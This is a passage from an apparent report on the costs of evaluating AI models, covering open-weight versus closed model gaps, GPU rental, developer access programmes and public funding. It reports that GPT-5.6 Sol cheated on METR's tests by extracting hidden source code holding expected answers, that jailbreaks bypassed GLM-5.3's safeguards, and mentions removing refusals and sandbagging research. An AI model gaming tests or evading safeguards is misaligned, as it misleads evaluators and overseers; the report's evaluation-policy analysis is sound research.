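A team that downloads a model's weights needs no security screening and has no account that the developer could suspend. The developer can't retire the team's copy or put a new filter in front of it, so another group can repeat the study years later on the same model. The team can also read the activations, fine-tune the model without restriction, and train away its refusals to get a helpful-only version, which closed developers don't normally sell.

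Outsiders can sometimes compare a model before and after further training. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the Chinese company made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving its earlier model, Kimi K3, much more training after the initial stage. Both sets of weights are public, so anyone with enough hardware can study what the extra training changed. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of that training, because Moonshot also replaced some of the model's internal layers, as 问舟 (2026) reported for the Chinese site IT Home in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

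Open-weight models still come with licence terms, which a team should read before it publishes a modified version. Moonshot AI's download page for Kimi-K3.1-Pro, for example, lists a licence specific to that model. The weights also come without the training data, so a team can't use them to settle whether a model had already seen the test questions.

Some studies use an open-weight model because it is the model they want to learn about. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so the danger is real regardless of what closed models can do. Using an open-weight model as a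 substitute for a closed one needs more justification, starting with how far behind the open-weight model is.

### The size of the gap

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an Artificial Analysis index that puts old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight model, he looked up the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before December 3. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

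Other groups that have measured the gap with their own tests include Epoch AI (work collected in *Open-weight models*), Barry (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), the UK's AISI (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*), and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026, and an earlier report on DeepSeek).

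| Estimate | Open-weight model | Subject | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the leading American one | General ability | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
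| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

For GLM-5.2, CAISI named the closed models with similar ability, and the gaps in the table are the times between their releases and GLM-5.2's.

The disagreement comes partly from when each estimate was made. The gap between open-weight and closed models is smallest on the day a new open-weight model comes out and grows daily until the next one. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4 and 93 days behind a month later, though the model had not changed. Barry's estimate came out before that release, so it describes a different model from Raschka's.

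The gap between open and closed models also varies by subject, though not in a consistent direction. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the leading models in hacking than in general ability, while Epoch AI's figures suggest the reverse for open models this year. Developers can also widen a gap on purpose. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the weights, so K3.1 Pro's three-month gap probably shouldn't be taken as its gap in hacking.

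Open-weight models tend to lag further behind closed ones on longer tasks. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), GLM-5.2's results on AISI's 70 tests of narrow hacking skills were closest to those of a closed model released 4.3 months earlier, and its lag was somewhat longer on extended attacks against simulated networks.

None of these estimates counts unreleased models, so the true gap may be larger.

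### Whether public benchmarks flatter open models

When Artificial Analysis moved to version 5 of its index in October, the best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12. The new version takes 60% of its weight from tests with private questions or held-out answers. An obvious reading is that open-weight developers had trained on the public tests, or at least towards them. (The gap was 26 points for weights already released on that date. Moonshot has since published K3.1 Pro's, so 12 is the relevant figure for a model that anyone can download.)

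The individual results don't fit that reading very well. The best open-weight model trailed by 18 points on a coding test and 27 on a physics test, both of which Artificial Analysis describes as private. But the gaps were widest on HLE-Diamond (31 points) and Terminal-Bench-Science (29 points), which it doesn't describe as private. And K3.1 Pro beat every closed model on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The new tests are harder as well as more private, and either change could widen a gap.

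CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on public tests and on PortBench, a private test it built in which models translate programs into other programming languages.

| Test | Availability | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Public | 91% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | Public | 75% | 87% | 81% |
| ExploitBench (attacks on a browser engine) | Public | 21% | 38% | 41% |
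| PortBench (translating programs) | Private | 42% | 61% | 78% |

GPT-5.5 leads GLM-5.2 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, a public software test, and by 36 on PortBench, a private one. Some of the difference between these leads arises because scores bunch together near the top of an easy test, which comparing odds of success partly corrects for. GPT-5.5's odds are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-bench Verified and 5 times on PortBench, so the public test still seems to understate GPT-5.5's lead. However, Opus 4.8's odds are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests, and ExploitBench shows a wide gap even though it is public.

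Public benchmarks probably overstate open models' abilities somewhat, most of all when the benchmarks are old and nearly solved. I would put less weight on a benchmark's secrecy alone.

Results from ordinary use are consistent with this. 问舟 reported that K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models but 13th overall on Agent Arena, which scores models using more than 17,500 real user sessions. A team that wants to substitute an open-weight model for a closed one should first compare the two on a few of its own unpublished tasks.

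### Renting the machines

To run a model at a reasonable speed, a team has to fit all of its weights into GPU memory:

> Memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually store each parameter in 16 bits, and can compress it to 8 or 4 bits, which may lower performance. The estimates below assume H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, in servers of eight, at the $2.50 per hour used earlier for MLE-bench. They add a guessed 20% to the memory requirement to hold the text being processed. Running many long agent tasks at once would need more memory.

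| Model size | Precision | Weights | H100s | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters | 16-bit | 2.0 TB | 32 | $1,920 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 8-bit | 1.0 TB | 16 | $960 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 4-bit | 0.5 TB | 8 | $480 |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 16-bit | 5.6 TB | 88 | $5,280 |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 8-bit | 2.8 TB | 48 | $2,880 |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 4-bit | 1.4 TB | 24 | $1,440 |

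Paying a provider to host the model is usually far cheaper than renting GPUs to run it. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). If cached input costs a tenth of the ordinary rate, the 5-million-token run from the earlier worked example costs $2.70, and 100 tasks cost $270. Renting 48 H100s would be cheaper only above about 1,070 such runs a day.

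The difference arises because a host's customers share the hardware. K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, but all of them must be in memory. A host with thousands of customers keeps that memory in use, while a small team pays for it even when its agents are waiting for a program to finish. Hosts also compete, since any company can offer the same weights, and Gundlach and colleagues expect this to keep prices close to the cost of computing. They found that as of November 2025, open-weight models gave the best value on GPQA Diamond in the low and middle price range, though closed models still had the highest scores.

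A hosted open-weight model has some of the same problems as a closed one. The host may compress the weights, add a filter or log the test questions. CAISI avoided all hosted versions of GLM-5.2 and ran the downloaded weights on servers it rented, warning that results from an API might differ, especially on safeguards. It chose the 8-bit version because Z.ai seemed to use that one for its customers, then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. Evaluators who have the weights still need to work on elicitation, since CAISI's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended.

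### The extra cost of fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. With the usual method, the GPUs hold about 16 bytes per parameter, because each weight needs a gradient and several running totals. A trillion-parameter model needs 16 terabytes of GPU memory, which requires at least 200 H100s and costs $12,000 a day. K3.1 Pro would need 560 H100s, at $33,600 a day. These figures exclude the memory needed for the training text.

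Most elicitation studies can freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones, a method called LoRA. This needs not much more memory than running the model, so training a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits might cost $1,000 to $2,000 a day. Training on a few hundred examples takes little time, and engineers would probably spend longer getting the servers to work together.

Small models are much cheaper to train. Full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model, the size Greenblatt and colleagues used for their password-locked coding model, takes about 112 gigabytes of memory, or two H100s at $120 a day. With LoRA, one H100 is enough. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models of a year earlier or less. A doctoral student can use a small model for much of the work of developing a method, finding bugs in a harness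 or training dozens of variants.

### Shared inspection services

Some experiments require access to a large model's activations but no retraining, and renting a cluster for a few of them is wasteful. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by Northeastern University and funded by the US National Science Foundation, keeps open-weight models loaded on shared servers. Researchers use its software library, NNsight, to write short programs that specify which activations to read or change. The servers execute these programs as the model runs and return the results. Many researchers can share one copy of a model.

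The service has hosted Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights take 810 gigabytes at 16 bits, more than a server with eight H100s can hold. It works much like the remote white-box access that Casper and colleagues want closed developers to provide, except that the weights are already public and don't need protecting. However, researchers can use only the models it hosts and have to share its capacity. It is better suited to studying how models represent a user's politics than to running a benchmark of 1,000 long agent runs.

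### Which findings carry over to closed models

Findings about flaws in a test carry over most reliably from open-weight to closed models, because a wrong answer key or a solution in the project files is there whichever model takes the test. Researchers can use an open-weight model to find such flaws cheaply, although a closed model may exploit a loophole more or less often.

The statistical behaviour of open-weight models often carries over approximately to closed ones. Repeating each task would narrow the error bars about as much for GPT-5, a closed model, as for the open-weight agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested. A team can reasonably use variances from an open model to plan a study of a closed one, then check those variances against its first few dozen runs.

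Methods developed on open-weight models are worth trying on closed ones. For example, researchers developed attacks on open-weight models and then used them successfully on GPT-4 and Claude 2. But the success rate on one model doesn't predict the rate on another.

Results for open-weight and closed models clearly differed on safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so an independent replication would be useful. CAISI's tests of the earlier GLM-5.2 give some support. That model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack step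 by step. A study that tested only GLM-5.3 and generalized to "AI models" would have been badly wrong about Claude.

Findings about the effects of training are just as hard to transfer to closed models. If further training makes an open-weight model flatter its users, that shows such training can have this effect. Whether it happened in a particular closed product depends on the developer's data and methods, which outsiders can't see.

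When an open-weight model completes a task, closed models with higher general scores probably can too, though the ranking varies by task, as with K3.1 Pro's lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0. When the open-weight model fails, a closed model released the same day may still succeed, and the team has to pay for runs on that model to find out.

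## Access programmes and credits from AI developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all give researchers free API credits for their public models, which cover some of the cost of running evaluations. A few specialist evaluators get much deeper access, including to models that customers can't buy, but their contracts can give the developer a say in what they publish.

### Credits for researchers

The terms below come from the developers' own pages: OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program* and *Researcher Access Program FAQ*; a help page and an August 2026 announcement from Anthropic; and Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*, *Application guidelines* and eligibility rules for cloud credits.

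| Programme | Largest grant | Who can apply | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | $1,000, valid for 12 months | People at universities, research organisations and nonprofits that do research | Four reviews a year, then up to 6 weeks |
| Anthropic AI for Science | $50,000 per project | Any researcher | Monthly reviews |
| Google Gemini Academic Program | No stated amount | Staff and doctoral students at academic institutions | Monthly reviews |
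| Google Cloud research credits | $1,000 for doctoral students | Academics, and researchers at nonprofit research institutions | 6–8 weeks |

OpenAI's $1,000 would pay for 68 of the 100 GPT-6 Astra runs in the $1,450 example, or for four complete passes on the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol. The $1,000 is 2.5% of HAL's $40,000 cost. Anthropic's $50,000 is more than HAL cost, but it pays only for Anthropic's models, and HAL compared models from different companies. To make such a comparison with credits, a team would have to win a grant from each developer.

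The waiting time matters almost as much as the amount. An applicant who just misses one of OpenAI's reviews can wait more than four months for the credits. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra's successor only two months after Astra, so a team that applied to test Astra might receive the credits after it had been replaced. The credits work on any public model, which helps a team studying a general question but not one trying to test a new release quickly.

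AI for Science also doesn't suit evaluators well, because it is meant for people who use Claude to do science. Anthropic judges applications partly on how valuable Claude would be to the project, and a study that might show Claude doing badly does not obviously meet that criterion. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program suits evaluators better because it offers free credits specifically for research on AI safety and alignment. Google lists evaluations and benchmarks among its priority subjects, but its Gemini programme excludes independent nonprofits that aren't academic research organisations.

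Researchers who receive credits from OpenAI or Anthropic must still follow the company's ordinary rules. OpenAI invites proposals on how people could misuse its models, including red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), but holds the researchers to its usage policies. Anyone it suspends can appeal through the help centre. Anthropic tells people who study jailbreaks that its enforcement team will act if their prompts break the rules too often. Researchers could therefore lose their accounts for doing the work the credits were meant to support.

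OpenAI and Anthropic both offer separate access to people with a professional need for restricted abilities. OpenAI asks organisations seeking verified access for biology to declare that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider threats and a named person who watches for them. It also requires notice of suspected misuse within 24 hours. For security work, OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers subsidised use of a service for finding and fixing software flaws, but does not guarantee that applicants will get it. Anthropic enrolled the first participants in a similar programme for life scientists in 2026. These programmes are for defending networks or doing biology, so an evaluator who wants to measure how dangerous a model is would need a different agreement.

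### Early access for selected evaluators

Anthropic reserves unreleased models for "a very limited number" of testing partners. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes OpenAI's wider set of arrangements. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside organisations early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards and some of its own results. Several could also read the model's raw reasoning.

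In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning, a guide to setting up its own agent software, and answers to a risk questionnaire.

Even so, METR didn't get a result it trusted. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if it counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Deep access made the test possible, but METR still relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

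The time for pre-deployment testing is usually short. The figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who compiled them with an AI model and spot-checked them. They cover only disclosed durations.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
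| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks, with access from 4 weeks before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Several of these periods are too short for METR's standard measurement if a server breaks, let alone for a new experiment. Apollo Research first received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release. It judged that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop and "decided to not provide any formal assessment" of the model.

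Another drawback of testing early is that the developer may still be changing the model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards.

Some invitations require much less equipment. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible, which it says requires infrastructure that few organisations outside the major labs have. It asked outsiders to review the methods and results instead of repeating the experiment. They spent several weeks on the review, and OpenAI changed its training process in response. For GPT-5, it asked biology specialists to try their own scenarios on a helpful-only model and score its advice. A small team with the right expertise could do either job if the developer invited it.

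### Payment and the right to publish

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors money, API credits or both, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the result. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says the organisation accepts no compensation for this work, but does accept access and free tokens from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Without free tokens, METR's usual 1,000 or so runs would cost about $14,500, at $14.50 per run. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, asks some companies to cover its costs and discloses in its public reports whether it received funding.

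Control over publication is a bigger problem than payment. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. Under one, evaluators can publish non-commercial research only after OpenAI approves it in writing. The outputs of non-public models are confidential, as is any work the evaluator produces using them.

The definition of "non-public" covers every version that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date, so results from a tested version stop being confidential on that ground once it is released. But an early checkpoint or a helpful-only version may never be released, and testing these versions often reveals the most about a model's abilities. Another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but a two-year-old result is no use to someone deciding whether to rely on a new model.

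METR reported that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sides had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. METR could freely publish anything based solely on information that was already public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability".

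Anthropic tried narrower review rights in a pilot that gave three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, access to data on how people use Claude. According to Anthropic (2026), it could review the work for user privacy, confidential information, material that might help people break its rules, and accuracy. The agreements explicitly allowed the researchers to publish findings that were inconvenient for the company. Anthropic could still treat a disagreement about interpretation as a question of accuracy.

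Each group in the pilot designed its own questions, which Claude answered for about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only the categories and percentages, so they couldn't check whether Claude had classified a conversation correctly. Anthropic found that privacy reviews made the work slow and expensive, and hadn't yet decided whether it could run the programme on a larger scale.

### Can an invited evaluator be independent?

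An AI developer usually chooses who tests its model and negotiates the terms, and the model's release date limits how long the test can last. Brundage and colleagues write that the public rarely sees these contracts, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Evaluators also have a reason to avoid disputes with a developer if they want to test its next model.

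Longpre and colleagues argued in 2024 that researcher access programmes represented too little of the research community, provided too little money and weren't independent of the companies' interests, so they couldn't replace independent access. Evidence on how sponsorship affects results is better in medicine than in AI. A 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices reached favourable conclusions more often than studies with other funding.

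Some public evidence suggests that evaluators who rely on developers for access can still act independently. METR reported a record rate of cheating by an OpenAI model, even though OpenAI had to approve the report, and Apollo declined to give Opus 4.6 a formal assessment. However, readers can't see reports that a company blocked or that an evaluator decided not to write.

Evaluators can also reveal too much to the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly. If a developer can read the test questions, it can train the next model on them. OpenAI deletes the data from some tests for this reason. SecureBio keeps a separate set of tasks that it shares with nobody, and compares each model's results on these tasks with its results on the shared ones to look for signs that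 questions have leaked.

One proposed remedy, described in Tech Policy Press, is for developers to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund set up by their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. Evaluators would then depend less on any one company for income, but METR already takes no payment and still needed OpenAI's approval to publish. A fund would do little for independence unless evaluators also had a right to test models and publish the results.

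### Proposed minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, has written a standard called AEF-1 for its members' work. SecureBio helped develop it and has published an account of how it applies the standard:

- It asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, and says in its report if its access was insufficient.
- It discloses its funding and accepts none that depends on the results.
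- It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and writing of its public reports.
- It lets developers identify confidential business information, but not remove results because they are unfavourable.

AEF-1 also says that evaluators often need at least 20 business days to assess a substantially new system. The standard gives evaluators a shared position in negotiations, but it doesn't oblige a developer to agree. If the developer refuses, a member can disclose the shortcomings or turn down the work, and the developer can look for a less demanding evaluator.

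The plan from Brundage and colleagues, led by the auditing institute AVERI, puts more of the burden on developers. It rates audits by how much outsiders would still have to take on trust. All frontier developers would start at AI Assurance Level 1, which matches current best practice. The most advanced companies would soon move to level 2, where auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. Levels 3 and 4, where auditors would verify still more for themselves, aren't yet feasible.

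The plan also calls for standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. A separate body would supervise the auditors. These requirements favour large, permanent organisations, and higher levels would cost more. Small teams could still take part as subcontractors or consortium members, for instance by supplying virology expertise that a general auditor lacks.

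### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for evaluators and found none suitable. They also agree to give some outside evaluators free access after release, and not to retaliate against those who follow the rules. The promise not to retaliate resembles the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

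Like AEF-1, the code treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. In the table, GPT-5 is the only model released after the code with an access period that long, and only if the period is counted from when METR received its first checkpoint. AISI had only three working days with Opus 4.6. These disclosures suggest that 20 days has not become normal practice, but they don't prove a breach, because other evaluators may have had longer and the code allows exceptions.

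Outsiders can't easily check the rest. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that developers' average score had fallen from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, and listed limited third-party involvement among the weaknesses of their evaluations. In June 2026, the European Commission was still seeking advice on what independence and qualifications to require of evaluators (*Call for participants*, 2026), so developers had considerable freedom to decide whom to invite during the code's first year.

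## Public and philanthropic funding for evaluation

Governments and charities can fund evaluation without giving an AI company a say over the results. They test models themselves, make grants to researchers, and provide time on public computers. Each helps with a different problem, and none may quite suit an outside team that mainly needs a few thousand dollars for model usage.

### What Britain gets for £66 million a year

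AISI puts its budget at £66 million per financial year, or about $88 million at the exchange rate in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It has more than 100 technical staff and priority use of public computing worth over £1.5 billion. The continuous testing programme costed earlier would cost nearly $1.2 million a year before model usage. AISI could pay for more than 70 such programmes, though it also researches safeguards, advises ministers and funds other researchers.

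HM Treasury promised AISI another £120 million in October (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026) but did not say how many years the money would cover.

AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published its findings six days later. The New York Times reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and that its staff needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. Outside teams also benefit because AISI gives away Inspect and has published its experiments on token budgets, which few universities could have afforded to run.

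AISI's main weakness is that it can test unreleased models only if developers let it, and more money would not change that. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access, or that anyone will act if AISI and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe. AISI's researchers also don't learn how the leading models were trained. Outside its senior leadership, AISI pays at most £145,000 a year, while some of its staff have turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies.

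The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a regulator that can compel access, as reported in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The government defended the voluntary system in August but did not rule out a law, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

By the end of November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, was calling for independent experts to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies (Byrne, 2026, transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. Burnham did not address the redactions in his answer.

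### The American centre and the European AI Office

CAISI, the US government's evaluation centre, expected a budget of about $10 million in 2026, roughly a ninth of AISI's annual budget. It also relies on voluntary agreements with developers. Despite these limits, it produced some of the best public evidence on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, including the PortBench results for GLM-5.2.

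CAISI is less certain to keep doing evaluation work in public. In 2025 the government refocused it on national security, including weaknesses in foreign AI systems. Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months in office, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). By November CAISI still had no permanent leader, its staff were reporting to the White House, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A bill to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding had passed a House committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill might make CAISI's budget safer, but that would not by itself oblige CAISI to publish.

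Unlike Britain and the United States, the European Union has the legal power to demand access to general-purpose AI models for evaluation. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, with access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers that refuse. The fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office does this work, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with testing for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

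Those contracts are one of the few ways an outside team could get both payment and legal backing for testing a model. But the testers would be working for a regulator and couldn't assume they would be free to publish their findings.

### Grants to outside researchers

AISI also funds outside research. Its £5 million Challenge Fund offered up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The Alignment Project, which AISI runs with other governments, companies and charities, offers money and computing, as Greenberg reported for the news site Digit. The project funds research on keeping AI systems under control, so an ordinary benchmark of office work would probably not qualify.

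Other funders have made grants of very different sizes. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the charity Open Philanthropy started a programme on the safety of systems that learn from data. Canada's AI safety institute funds small projects through CIFAR, a research organisation. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, requested proposals in 2025 specifically on measuring what AI can do. Schmidt Sciences, another charity, made a round of grants on the science of AI safety that year.

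| Programme | Size of award | Compared with the programmes costed earlier |
|---|---|---|
| AISI Challenge Fund | Up to £200,000 (about $267,000) | About four-fifths of building and running a 100-task benchmark |
| NSF, smaller projects | Up to $800,000 over three years | More than two such benchmarks |
| Canadian catalyst grants | C$100,000 (roughly US$70,000) for a year | Nearly two small studies with an existing benchmark |
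| Open Philanthropy, 2025 call | $200,000 to $5 million | At the top end, several years of continuous testing |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2025 round | About $370,000 on average | Slightly more than one new benchmark |

These comparisons leave out university overheads, which can take a large part of a grant.

In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI worked with several charities to set up the AI Safety Fund, which started with more than $10 million. A pooled fund makes researchers less dependent on any one company, but some of the money still comes from the companies whose models they test.

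Awards of this size are enough for most of the studies described so far. They can usually pay for the use of closed models too, because applicants can budget API fees as a research expense. Schmidt's 2025 grants also came with API access from OpenAI.

Timing is the bigger difficulty, as it is with developers' credits. NSF aims to decide on most proposals within six months, about three times as long as GPT-6 Astra remained OpenAI's leading model. Researchers can't expect to receive a grant for testing a particular new model while that model is still new.

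A team can request funding to build a method and promise to apply it to whichever models are current when the test is ready. It then has to guess how much running those models will cost. Between October and November, the cost per task of the leading model on the Artificial Analysis index rose so much that a budget based on the October figure would have covered 38% of the planned tasks. A sensible application would include a reserve for model usage and list the models the team will drop if prices rise.

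Grants also end, so a three-year award can pay for a good benchmark and leave nobody to repair its tasks in the fourth year. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that overall federal research funding is set to fall in 2027, which may make renewals harder for American researchers to win. The $5 billion in the title is for using AI in science.

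### Processor hours and API credits

Public computing is the most generous form of support, but the least useful for testing closed models. Britain's Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips that each include a GPU similar to an H100. Germany's JUPITER, part of the European Union's EuroHPC programme, has about 24,000. In the United States, the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) has given researchers time on government and commercial machines since 2024. Schemes like these typically give successful applicants a number of free processor hours.

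Suppose a university group wins 10,000 GPU-hours. At the $2.50 an hour used earlier, they are worth $25,000. The group could use them to:

- run Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8 bits on 48 GPUs for almost nine days;
- fully fine-tune a trillion-parameter model on 200 GPUs for about two days;
- supply the hardware for five passes through MLE-bench, though not the tokens if the agent is a closed model.

Outside researchers can't run GPT-6 Astra on their own hardware because OpenAI doesn't release the weights. $25,000 in API credits would pay for about 1,700 of the Astra runs in the worked example, but none of them would give access to the model's activations.

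How well processor hours meet evaluators' needs depends on the research question. They are very useful for studying sandbagging, training variants of a model or checking what an open-weight model can do after someone retrains it. They have also become a better substitute for API credits as open-weight models have narrowed the gap with closed models. The AI Security Institute put their lag on hacking at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and more recently at 4 to 7 months. But a team that wants to know whether a closed product gives bad medical advice still needs to send requests to that product, however many GPUs it can borrow.

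Supercomputers are also poorly suited to evaluating agents. They usually run jobs from a queue and stop them after a fixed time, often about a day. An agent evaluation needs a model that stays loaded while dozens of agents wait for their programs to finish, and some tasks need internet access that the operators may not allow. Engineers can solve these problems, but a small team would be using scarce staff time to save money on model usage, which was already fairly cheap at K3.1 Pro's hosted price.

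A few public schemes include access to closed models. When NAIRR's pilot began, OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and social impacts. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats, so it isn't mainly an evaluator. In both cases the developers provide the credits, so an evaluator supported this way has public funding but still depends on model credits from the companies it tests.

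Governments could instead buy model usage at the ordinary price. The state has already paid for its supercomputers, but their managers can't trade spare hours for model usage, so API fees would require new money every year. But giving 100 projects $5,000 each would cost only $500,000, less than 1% of AISI's annual budget. Each grant would cover more than half of the $8,700 that a six-model comparison costs in the worked example, and would probably be worth more to a graduate student than 10,000 GPU-hours.

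### A common public service

A public body could run the expensive tests once on each important model and publish the records for everyone to analyse. If it instead gave the same credits to 100 teams, it would pay for many of the same runs repeatedly.

A service that tests 24 newly released models a year on 1,000 existing tasks would cost roughly $2.1 million a year, which is about 2% of AISI's budget or a fifth of CAISI's. If 900 runs of each model stop at 5 million tokens and 100 continue to 50 million, model usage costs $27,550 per model at the worked example's prices, or about $660,000 a year. The continuous programme costed earlier would also need about 1.6 more people to handle the extra models.

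If four university groups each bought the same runs, they would spend more than that on tokens alone. With 1,000 tasks, researchers could also detect a gap of about 4.4 points between two models, by the formula given earlier.

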